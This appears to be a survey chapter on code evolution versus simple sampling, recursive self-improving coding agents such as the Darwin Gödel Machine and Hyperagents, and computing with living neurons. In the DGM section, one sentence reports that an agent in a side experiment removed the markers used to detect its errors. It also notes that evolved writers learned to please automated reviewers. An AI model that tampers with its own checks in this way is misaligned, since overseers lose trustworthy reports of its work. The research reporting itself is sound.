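A capable language model can write good programs without evolution, so the model alone may account for some of code evolution's success. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, by Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal, tests this by giving simple baselines and code evolution the same $20 budget on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems.

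The evolutionary system in the test was ShinkaEvolve, which the Japanese company Sakana AI built as an open alternative to AlphaEvolve. It is designed to need few candidates, by choosing parents carefully, rejecting programs too similar to earlier ones and learning which language models to call. Gideoni's team compared it with two much simpler methods. *Independent sampling* asks a model for many complete programs and keeps the best. *Sequential sampling* asks for a batch, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran and asks for another batch. Its candidates build on earlier ones, but it doesn't favour programs with better scores until the end.

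| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
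| Spheres touching a central one, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. They also ran faster on the mathematical problems, taking one to three hours instead of about ten, because they can test many programs at once.

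The comparison has weaknesses. Gideoni's team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may explain some of the differences. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much larger than $20, and none of the cheap methods came close to its result on the touching-spheres problem. Still, anyone who claims that an elaborate evolutionary system is worth its complexity should now have to show that it beats simple sampling on the same budget.

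As with AgentNAS, the search space mattered more than the choice of method. When Gideoni's team rewrote the uncertainty inequality to allow a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482. The original searches had improved the bound by 0.0002, and the new formulation improved it by a further 0.0039. Hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circles includes the best known result and suggests where to put the large circles. The system reached its published result in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three without them. Some apparent search efficiency may therefore come from human advice.

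Other evidence suggests that the design of the search has some effect. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open system beat two others, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. But these comparisons are all between evolutionary systems, so they don't show that any of them beats sampling.

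Building on earlier programs probably matters more than selecting the best of them. Sequential sampling, which builds without selecting, had a slightly better average rank than ShinkaEvolve, and both did better than independent sampling. AlphaEvolve's matrix search needed 15 successive mutations, which would be hard to reproduce with a single request to a model.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four open systems, each run lasting 100 steps. The lineage from the starting program to the best one was short, typically six steps for mathematical problems and four for programming contests. Most of the other candidates were dead ends. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code that the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Some of this repetition may be harmless, since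 short lines recur in any code and undoing a bad change is sensible, but the share rose over time in 118 of the runs.

They also went back to 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and gave a model the prompt from each moment ten times. The new programs nearly always ran. They were almost never identical to the original, but they typically achieved 76 per cent of its score, so the information in the prompt was enough to recover much of the gain with a different program.

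The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although edits that changed the algorithm's structure were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues therefore tuned only the numbers in programs taken from the middle of mathematical runs, using Bayesian optimisation with 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score from the whole run. In one run, the evolutionary search reached 0.521 after 100 steps, while tuning an earlier program from the same run reached 0.886. For problems like these, it would often be cheaper to stop the language model once it has found a good structure and then tune the numbers with an ordinary optimiser.

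## Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs its users supply but doesn't change its own search code, which Google's engineers wrote. Other systems rewrite their own code. Their builders hope for *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system's improvements also make it better at producing further improvements. The systems from 2025 and 2026 solve more programming tasks after rewriting themselves. The evidence that they also get better at rewriting themselves is weaker, and none of them changes the language model it relies on.

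### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea its strictest form in 2003. His *Gödel machine*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, starts with a program in two parts. One part deals with the outside world and the other searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that people write down in advance, which describe the machine's hardware, its surroundings, its goal and its own code. The machine may rewrite any of that code, including the proof searcher, but only once it has proved that

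expected utility if it makes the change now > expected utility if it goes on searching

where utility is a number that measures how well it achieves its goal. Going on searching includes the chance of finding a better change later, so the proof also establishes that waiting would not pay. The Gödel machine would therefore avoid the local optima that trap evolutionary searches, as long as its axioms were true.

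Proofs about code are sometimes feasible. STOKE can prove that a faster multiplication routine is correct, but it only has to show that two short programs always give the same output. Proving that a change makes an agent better at fixing bugs is much harder. Suppose the agent now sees whole files, and the change would show it only the lines it asks for. A proof that this helps would need axioms about which bugs people are going to report, and a theorem about how a network with billions of weights will respond to the shorter text. Nobody knows how to write down either. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which might suit one project and confuse the agent on another.

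Even in principle, the machine would have to pass up some good changes, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The practical difficulty arises long before this limit matters.

### Tests instead of proofs

Later systems test changes to their code instead of requiring proof that the changes help. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023, has an "improver" that takes a program and a way of scoring it, uses a language model to generate new versions, and returns the best. The improver can also run on its own code, scored by how well it improves other programs. This made the improver better with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. SICA, by Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison (2025), is a coding agent that edits its whole codebase, starting each time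 from the best version so far. Its success rate on a sample of bug-fixing tasks rose from 17 to 53 per cent.

The best-known system is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI. It starts with one *agent*, a program in which a foundation model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command, and receives the result. The *scaffold* is the ordinary code around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. DGM's first scaffold has only two tools, one that runs commands and one that views or replaces whole files. The foundation model that edits the scaffold, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changes.

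Each iteration produces one new agent:

1. DGM draws a parent from its archive at random. The odds favour agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. An analysis of the parent's logs from benchmark tasks leads to a proposal for one new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
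4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts about 50 more. On the main benchmark, a child that solves over 40 per cent of these tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
5. Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

DGM relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher score on coding tasks will also do step 3 better, because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. Zhang and her co-workers ran it on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problem reports from Python projects, and it checks each solution with tests, some of which later proved faulty. Polyglot has 225 exercises in six programming languages. After 80 iterations on each, the best agents did much better than the first one:

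| Where the agent evolved | Where it was tested | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Picking the best of 80 agents partly selects for luck. The success rate rose by 24 points, from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent, on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but by 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench figure of 50.0 per cent is probably a little high too, because it comes from tasks used in the search. Luck can't explain most of it, because the agent from the SWE-bench search also doubled the success rate on Polyglot, which that search had not used.

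With the first scaffold, the newer Claude model scored 19.0 per cent, no better than the older one's 20.0 per cent. The newer model scored 59.5 per cent with the evolved scaffold, so the basic tools in the first scaffold had been limiting its performance.

The edits that DGM found are sensible and rather ordinary, similar to methods that human designers of coding agents use. They let it view a file by line numbers and replace a particular passage instead of the whole file. They also let it make several attempts at a task, use what had happened in earlier attempts, and have a foundation model pick the best solution. On SWE-bench, the best agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the organisers had reproduced, but worse than the best proprietary agents.

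Zhang and colleagues also ran two ablations. In the first, the original agent made every edit, so its children could improve but the editor couldn't. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the second, DGM had no archive and always edited the latest working version, so one bad change made the next improvement harder. Both versions did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. The history of the best SWE-bench agent also shows why the archive is useful. Two of its ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

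The first ablation matters more for recursive self-improvement because it distinguishes improvement in the agent being edited from improvement in the agent doing the editing. It suggests that the editing agent did improve, but how much is hard to say because a DGM run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent, and is expensive to repeat.

The agents ran in isolated software containers with time limits. Zhang and her colleagues report no malicious behaviour, although in a side experiment an agent removed the markers used to detect its errors.

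### Judging an agent by its descendants

DGM picks parents largely by their own scores, but an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), by Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues, scores an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score is the number of tasks the clade has solved divided by the number it has attempted.

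Suppose each agent is tested on 10 tasks. Agent A solves 6 and its two children solve 2 each, while agent B solves 4 and its two children solve 6 and 7. DGM would favour A as a parent because A's own score is higher. HGM adds the children's results to the parent's, which gives A 10 out of 30 and B 17 out of 30, so it would favour B, whose code seems easier to build on.

HGM also spreads its testing differently. It hands out tasks one at a time, and it creates a new agent only when

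(number of task attempts so far)^α ≥ number of agents

With α at 0.6, 100 attempts allow about 16 agents and 800 allow about 55. The method draws a random number for each agent from a range around that agent's success rate, then tests the agent with the highest number. The range is wide for agents with few results, so new agents get a chance, while an agent that keeps failing soon stops being tested.

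A theorem connects HGM to Schmidhuber's machine. As *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, perfect knowledge of every clade's potential would be enough to implement a Gödel machine if the way of scoring is fixed. HGM has only an estimate of that potential from a few dozen results, so the theorem explains why measuring clades is reasonable but doesn't guarantee that the search finds good agents.

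Two later systems keep this kind of search but give the editor more information. In DGM and HGM, each edit is based on one agent's attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also shows the editor pairs of attempts, either by the same agent at different tasks or by two agents from different lineages at the same task. If an agent fails two unrelated tasks, the cause is more likely to be a weakness in the agent than a peculiarity of either task. The paper's evolved scaffold raised an open Qwen model's success rate on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent.

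*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the records of the whole population of agents. One search with an earlier method used 60 tasks, and the best agent failed 9 that at least one other agent had solved. On one task, 6 of 17 agents succeeded, 10 made empty submissions and one submitted only tests. More retries had not reliably helped. The editor found that the agent could finish without checking whether it had changed anything, so it added that check. The method solved 72.1 per cent of 200 SWE-bench tasks, 3.2 percentage points more than the earlier method, and used 36 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text that language models process and providers charge for).

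However, the gap between the population and its best agent partly reflects luck. If every agent has the same 20 per cent chance of solving a task, at least one of 17 agents will solve it 98 per cent of the time. The agent that succeeds has no extra skill that an edit could transfer to the others.

### Letting the improver change

DGM can't edit the routine that decides what to improve (step 2), which people wrote for coding tasks. This seriously restricts DGM for other kinds of work, because evolving to write better poetry doesn't make an agent better at editing Python.

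In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine two agents in one editable program: a *task agent*, which does the work, and a *meta agent*, which edits both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts out very simple. It receives the locations of the code and earlier results and the number of iterations left, and it may change anything in the code. The archive and the rule for choosing parents remain the same as in DGM.

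The team tested this on several kinds of task, running each method five times. On Polyglot, it improved about as much as DGM had. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot training, the agent writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot to move. The table gives median scores on test tasks that were not used in the search.

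| Method | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM, as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM, customised by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The improvement in paper review looks larger than it was because the first agent scored 0.0 for giving its answers in the wrong format. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on an even mix of accepted and rejected papers, so it is fairer to compare the evolved agents' accuracy of about 70 per cent with 50 per cent than with zero.

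Hyperagents' lead over the hand-customised DGM, 0.710 against 0.590, is not statistically significant. This is weak evidence either way, because with five pairs of runs the team's test can give a significant result only if one method wins all five. Hyperagents clearly matched a system that people had adapted to each task, and did so without needing anyone to adapt Hyperagents itself.

The search had rewarded only walking, but the robot test was to get the body as high off the ground as possible. The reward functions from Hyperagents nearly always made the robot jump, while those from the customised DGM often left it standing as tall as it could, which is a local optimum.

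The transfer test is the most direct attempt so far to measure whether a system has become better at improving. Zhang and colleagues took evolved agents from the paper-review and robot runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the meta agent, so it could edit the task agent but not itself, and measured how much the task agent's score rose in 50 iterations.

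| What came from the earlier runs | Median improvement in 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so it had learned something general about improving agents. Meta agents from the customised DGM runs had not, and their improvement was also 0.0.

Among other things, the meta agents had learned to write code that recorded every version's scores and showed whether recent versions were better than earlier ones. They also kept notes. In one, they observed that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, while version 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining the two. In a later note, they wrote that the next change had gone too far, with version 66 accepting 94 per cent of papers, and suggested clearer grounds for rejection.

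The comparison also depends on how crude the starting point was. When frozen, the original meta agent could not raise the score above zero in 50 iterations. When it could edit itself for 200 iterations, it reached 0.610 on the same grading task. Runs that began with the evolved agents reached 0.640, again not a significant difference. The earlier experience gave the system a head start, but there is no good evidence that it led to a higher final score.

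Another run had less room for improvement because the team started it from ProofAutoGrader, a strong human-written program for grading such solutions. The run raised the program's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent.

### Letting the evaluator change

Some work, such as writing scientific papers, has no benchmark, because a program can't test a paper the way it can test code. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its evaluators along with the agents they judge. "Red Queen" refers to the hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

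The search runs in epochs. Within each epoch, one fixed evaluator, such as a reviewer of papers, scores every writer. Meanwhile, the search evolves rival reviewers and scores them on papers whose real accept-or-reject decisions are known. The best reviewer becomes the evaluator for the next epoch.

The search chooses the best reviewer by a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the accuracies that are plausible given the results so far. This estimate depends on the amount of evidence as well as the success rate. A reviewer that was right 9 times out of 10 gets about 0.64, so the search prefers one that was right 80 times out of 100, which gets about 0.73.

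When the search replaces a reviewer, it deletes every score that depended on that reviewer. Otherwise a writer with 8 acceptances out of 10 from a lenient reviewer would rank above a better writer with 4 out of 10 from a strict one.

Iacob and colleagues compared this with a version of Hyperagents that uses HGM's search and a fixed evaluator. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, they added an evolved code reviewer to the usual tests. Using GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, the resulting agent solved 82.1 per cent of unseen tasks, against 75.0 per cent for the comparison system, so the reviewer helped even where tests existed.

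The results on papers are harder to interpret. On average, four automated reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the best evolved writer's papers and 21.8 per cent of the comparison system's. But the reviewers' acceptance rates for the best writer ranged from 5 to 86 per cent, and no human reviewed any of the papers. The writers became better at satisfying automated reviewers, but their papers may not have improved.

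The team found and reduced a bias towards machine-written papers, which the comparison system's reviewer accepted 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. In later epochs, the search rewarded new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepts about 30 per cent of both human and machine-written papers. These equal rates may still be unfair, because nobody established how good the machine-written papers were.

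On mathematical proofs, the best evolved prover averaged 4.33 marks out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system, each with a margin of error of about 0.4. Without the evolved grader on the grading panel, the evolved prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine extends the idea behind Hillis's parasites to work that takes judgment, but its evaluators must be checked against human judgments, in this case real conference decisions and experts' marks on proofs. Without them, the system could not distinguish a better evaluator from a more lenient one.

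### Improving without task scores

Testing is the expensive part of these searches. ELITE, which a team including Schmidhuber published in November 2026, leaves it out. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe a loop that runs for ten generations:

1. A language model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
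2. The system makes each change separately, in seven copies of the same parent.
3. Simple automatic checks discard copies that don't run or that break the rules on what may change.
4. The language model reads the remaining copies, decides which of the changes are compatible, and writes them into a single child.
5. The child replaces its parent if it passes stricter checks, which include short trial runs. Otherwise the parent stays.

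In one generation, the parent's tool for running commands quit when a command printed a lot of text, and it didn't report whether the command had failed. One copy fixed the first problem, another fixed the second, and the child fixed both. The child's tool returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct error code, which is clearly an improvement even without a benchmark.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with DGM and HGM, using the same starting agent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. The figures are averages of three runs, except the resource-use figures for DGM and HGM, which come from one run each.

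| | First agent | DGM | HGM | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Task attempts during the search | | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Cost | | $45 | $30 | $8 |

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, ELITE came within two tasks of the others. This comparison favors DGM and HGM, because they evolved on the 60 tasks used for it. On the other two benchmarks, which none of the three had used, DGM did slightly worse than the first agent, HGM did slightly better, and ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points. Repeated selection on 60 tasks seems to have produced agents suited to those tasks. The original DGM transferred better, but it started from a weaker agent with more general faults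 to fix.

The running times are less comparable because DGM made one edit at a time while ELITE made up to seven at once, and the three searches stopped at different points. DGM produced only about 25 agents here, compared with 80 in its original runs.

In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, most of the improvement came from the first accepted child, which raised the score from 60.0 to 81.7 per cent. Four more accepted children added only 5 points. Six of the seven separate copies in that first step had scored between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent. Nearly any sensible edit helped, probably because the starting agent had obvious faults that a good programmer would notice on reading the code. The seventh copy scored only 3.3 per cent, so a single edit can also ruin an agent.

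Without the automatic checks, the final agents averaged 59.4 per cent, slightly worse than the first agent. In a single run, replacing the merging step with real test scores and keeping the best copy each time raised the result on SWE-bench Pro to 91.7 per cent but lowered it on both of the other benchmarks.

ELITE also improved a more polished starting agent, the established mini-swe-agent running Claude Opus 5.5. Again in a single run, the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent, this time more gradually, over six accepted children.

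*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) also uses no task scores, but its agents learn from records of earlier attempts at self-modification. For example, if an agent had trouble reading a long record, the next version might write itself a tool to do so. Over ten generations, the better of two lineages raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 65.2 to 73.0 per cent with DeepSeek models and from 43.8 to 55.1 per cent with OpenAI's. The search with DeepSeek models cost $4.03.

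Yang and colleagues repeated DGM's first ablation by having the original agent make every edit. The average success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 86.7 to 83.8 per cent with the DeepSeek models and from 76.2 to 74.6 per cent with OpenAI's, a difference of two to four tasks out of 120. The same ablation had left Hyperagents at zero in paper review. The effect was probably smaller here because the original SelfSearch agent, running on a strong model, could already edit code well, which left less room for improvement.

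### What stays fixed

Each successor to DGM automates another part of the process, but people still write the rest. None of the systems below changes its foundation model.

| System | What it may change | What people fix, besides the foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | the improver program | the tasks and their scoring |
| SICA | the agent's code | the benchmark and the rule of building on the best version |
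| DGM | the agent's code | how it chooses parents and what to improve; the benchmark |
| HGM | the agent's code | the scoring of clades; the benchmark |
| Hyperagents | the task agent and the meta agent | how it chooses parents; the tasks and their scoring |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | task agents, meta agent and evaluators | the human judgments that rank evaluators; the rule for replacing them |
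| ELITE | the agent's code | the steps for proposing and merging changes; the checks |
| SelfSearch | the agent's code, including how it modifies itself | the loop that connects the model to its tools; spending limits; general directions for the search |

*Hyperagents* reports results from fixed sets of tasks, fixed scoring and frozen models, and states that they "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The paper includes early experiments in which the system also changed how it chooses parents, but the main results don't depend on them.

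A frozen model also limits how much a better scaffold can add. The Red Queen experiments on DeepSWE included GPT-6 Astra in mini-swe-agent at three reasoning settings. At the low setting, the evolved scaffold raised the success rate from 68.8 to 82.1 per cent, a gain of 13.3 points. At the medium setting it gained 8.9 points, and at the high setting only 2.7, from 83.0 to 85.7. The search had used the low setting, so its scaffold may suit that one best. But when the model has more time to reason, it probably also does for itself much of what the scaffold did, such as checking its work.

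DGM could in principle also rewrite the code that trains its foundation model, since that is a program too. Zhang and colleagues left this for later because training such a model takes so much computing. The search would also need a different way of testing its changes. DGM can test a new editing tool in a few hours, and it can tolerate most of its attempts failing. A search that tested its changes by training 80 large language models would cost far more than any of these systems did.

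## Computing with living neurons and DNA

The agents that rewrite their own code run on ordinary chips and rely on a language model that someone else trained at great expense. Living neurons change their own connections without a program, and some researchers hope to use this so that nobody has to write a learning procedure. Others compute with DNA because a drop of liquid can hold trillions of strands that all react at the same time. Both approaches work in the laboratory, but so far they have mostly shifted the human work to other tasks.

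### Connecting neurons to a computer

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A computer can detect these pulses and can set them off with small currents. Researchers usually take a little blood or skin, turn some of its cells into stem cells and then into neurons, and grow these on a *multielectrode array*, a chip dotted with tiny electrodes. The neurons connect to each other in no planned pattern. Software then runs a loop:

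1. *Encoding* turns information, such as the position of a ball, into a choice of which electrodes to pulse, how fast and how strongly.
2. The neurons respond, and spikes spread through the culture.
3. *Decoding* counts the spikes near certain electrodes and converts the counts into an action.
4. *Feedback* stimulates the culture in one way after a success and in another after a failure. Activity changes the connections between neurons, so the culture may respond differently next time.

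Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, write one pass through the first three steps as

*y* = *d*(*b*(*e*(*x*)))

where *e* is the encoder, *b* the biological network and *d* the decoder. People write *e* and *d* as ordinary code. To show that the cells have learned something, an experimenter has to hold *e* and *d* still and find a change in *b*. The most publicised demonstration of 2026 did not do this.

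### DishBrain

The Australian company Cortical Labs built DishBrain, the best-known early system. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes how it connected roughly a million mouse or human cells to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, indicated its distance. Activity in some regions of the chip moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. The electrodes delivered a regular burst lasting a tenth of a second after a hit, and four seconds of pulses at random places and times after a miss.

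To explain why random pulses should discourage a behavior, the team relied on neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that neural systems act to make their inputs predictable. On this view, a culture settles into whatever activity leads to hits because hits bring predictable input. The paper also allows a more mechanical explanation, in which regular bursts strengthen the connections that were just active and random ones disrupt them, and the results fit both explanations.

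The controls are the best part of the study:

| Condition | What it checks | Improvement during the game? |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with full feedback | | yes |
| Nutrient fluid without cells | electrical artefacts | no |
| Kidney cells | any living cells | no |
| Neurons that get no information about the ball | spontaneous activity | no |
| Paddle driven by random numbers | luck | no |
| Silence after a miss | whether the random pulses matter | no, but better play than with no feedback |
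| No feedback, ball simply bounces on | whether information alone is enough | no |

The effect is moderate. For the human cultures, comparing the first five minutes with the last fifteen gives *t* = 10.44 over 138 sessions. If the test paired the start and end of each session, as seems likely, dividing *t* by √138 gives an average improvement of about 0.9 standard deviations. The figure for the mouse cultures is about 0.6. The human cultures also began worse than most of the controls, so part of their gain was catching up, although they finished ahead. The 138 sessions came from only 11 cultures, so the evidence is weaker than the tiny *p*-values suggest.

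The cultures did not play skilfully. A culture got through about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, or one every 17 seconds. Up to eight of those seconds went on feedback and rest after the miss, so the ball was in play for about nine. Kagan and colleagues also found no robust learning from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start again each session.

The word "sentience" in the title caused most of the argument. The paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In 2023 a group of thirty neuroscientists led by Fuat Balcı argued in the same journal that the experiment did not support claims of sentience or intelligence, and Kagan's team published a defence of its terms. The critics have the better case, because most people take sentience to mean the capacity to feel something, such as pain, and the experiment did not measure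 that. A spam filter that adapts to its user comes close to meeting the paper's definition. By 2026 Kagan was warning against reading too much into the cells. He said in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* that the system isn't even as complex as an insect.

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study also led by Cortical Labs, compared cultures with three deep reinforcement learning programs. The programs got 70 rallies of practice, about what a culture plays in one session, and the cultures did better on several measures. However, such programs start from random weights and normally train on thousands of games or more, so they have learned little after 70 rallies. They are also a strange choice when practice time is so short, since "move towards the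 ball" can be written as a one-line program.

### Brainoware

Another approach trains only the software that reads the living tissue. The tissue is an *organoid*, a small three-dimensional clump grown from stem cells, in this case resembling part of a brain. *Reservoir computing* sends signals into a complicated network that nobody trains, then fits a simple formula, the *readout*, to the network's output.

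A small example shows why this can work. Suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs, *a* and *b*, is on. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* can do this, because weights that give 1 for each input alone give 2 for both together. But if the reservoir happens to contain a unit whose value is *ab*, which is 1 only when both inputs are on, then the readout *a* + *b* − 2*ab* is always correct. The reservoir supplies an unplanned mix of such combinations, and ordinary statistical methods find the weights.

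Brainoware, which Feng Guo's group at Indiana University published in 2023, uses a brain organoid as the reservoir. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* describes how electrodes deliver the inputs and a computational layer decodes the responses, for tasks such as recognising speech and predicting a nonlinear equation. In the speech task, the system had to identify which of eight people was saying a Japanese vowel. Its accuracy rose with training from about 51 to 78 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

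A drug that blocks changes in the connections between neurons also prevented the improvement, which shows that the organoid adapted. But the readout, which is ordinary software, makes the decision. Conventional programs have identified speakers in a similar collection with over 90 per cent accuracy since 1999. For the equation, Guo's group reported that a standard neural network was slightly more accurate than Brainoware but needed 50 passes through the data rather than four.

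*Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026), a study of two-dimensional cultures at Dresden University of Technology, separates the decoder's contribution from the cells' more clearly. The team stimulated one culture with shrunken images of handwritten 0s and 1s, trained a decoder on its responses, then froze the decoder and switched on feedback. In the best configuration, accuracy was 91.9 per cent before feedback and 95.6 per cent with it, so the cells' adaptation can account for at most 3.7 percentage points. With the other ways of encoding the images, accuracy fell once feedback began, in one case from 85.9 to 62.1 per cent.

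These are also the best of 68 sessions. With four kinds of symbol instead of two, accuracy dropped to 50.6 per cent. A simple linear formula applied directly to the full-size images distinguishes 0s from 1s with more than 99 per cent accuracy, and it processes a thousand images in far less than three hours.

### Who was playing Doom?

Schottlender and colleagues rented their culture over the internet. It lives in a CL1, a box launched by Cortical Labs in 2025 that contains a chip of neurons, pumps, temperature control and a computer. In February 2026 the company released a video of a CL1 playing the 1993 shooter Doom. The independent programmer Sean Cole had written the first working version within days, after a hackathon with Stanford University.

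The cells did only part of the work. In the company's video, a demon on the left of the screen triggers electrodes on the left of the sensory area, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A clump of human brain cells on a computer chip*. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, went through the published code and found the following division of labour:

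| Job | What does it |
|---|---|
| Interpreting the screen and distances to walls | a neural network on an ordinary computer |
| Choosing the stimulation | the same network |
| Turning stimulation into spikes | the neurons |
| Turning spike counts into moves | a decoder on an ordinary computer |
| Improving play from rewards | PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm |

A comment in Cole's code reads "The CL1 device performs NO computation". It refers to the program on the device, which only passes signals to and from the cells, so it doesn't mean the cells contribute nothing. Cole's more serious warning is that the decoder tended to start playing on its own. He therefore added a switch that replaces the neurons' spikes with zeros or random numbers, so that anyone could check whether learning stops.

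Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, tried the switch on the software without living cells. He counted an episode as a breakthrough if it scored above −600, the minimum being −1,000. On the main computer, 27 per cent of episodes were breakthroughs with the signal intact, 7 per cent with random numbers and 8 per cent with zeros. He concluded that the decoder makes some use of its input.

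That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because none of these runs used neurons. The system can therefore improve without them, and a collapse in scores after someone removes the signal cannot prove that cells were learning. Zhou and colleagues report that Cortical Labs' simulator supplies random spikes or replays spontaneous activity. If Buntz's runs used it in the usual way, even the "intact" signal contained no information about the game. The difference in scores would then have to come from something else, such as the size and spread of the numbers reaching the decoder.

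Cole's documentation answers some of the doubts. It says that the video used a very simple decoder, that learning stopped with both kinds of replacement, and that rewards still rose after the team froze the encoder. It doesn't include scores for these tests or the number of cultures used. Scientific American adds that the hybrid outperformed the learning algorithm on its own, which suggests that the cells helped, perhaps by mixing the signals in a useful way, as an untrained reservoir does.

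Nobody yet knows how much of the Doom play the cells learned. Ordinary software did most of the processing and at least some of the learning. A proper test would freeze the encoder and decoder, leave the feedback on, and repeat the game with a drug that stops the neurons from adapting.

### A test with the software frozen

Zhou's team, from Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute, came much closer to such a test in a simpler game. An agent looks for food on a 6 × 6 grid. A sensor detects whether the smell is strongest to the left, ahead, or to the right or behind. The culture's activity determines whether the agent turns left, goes forward or turns right. The encoder, decoder and feedback rules stay fixed during each trial. The three output regions are equally far from the input region, so the layout doesn't favor the correct response.

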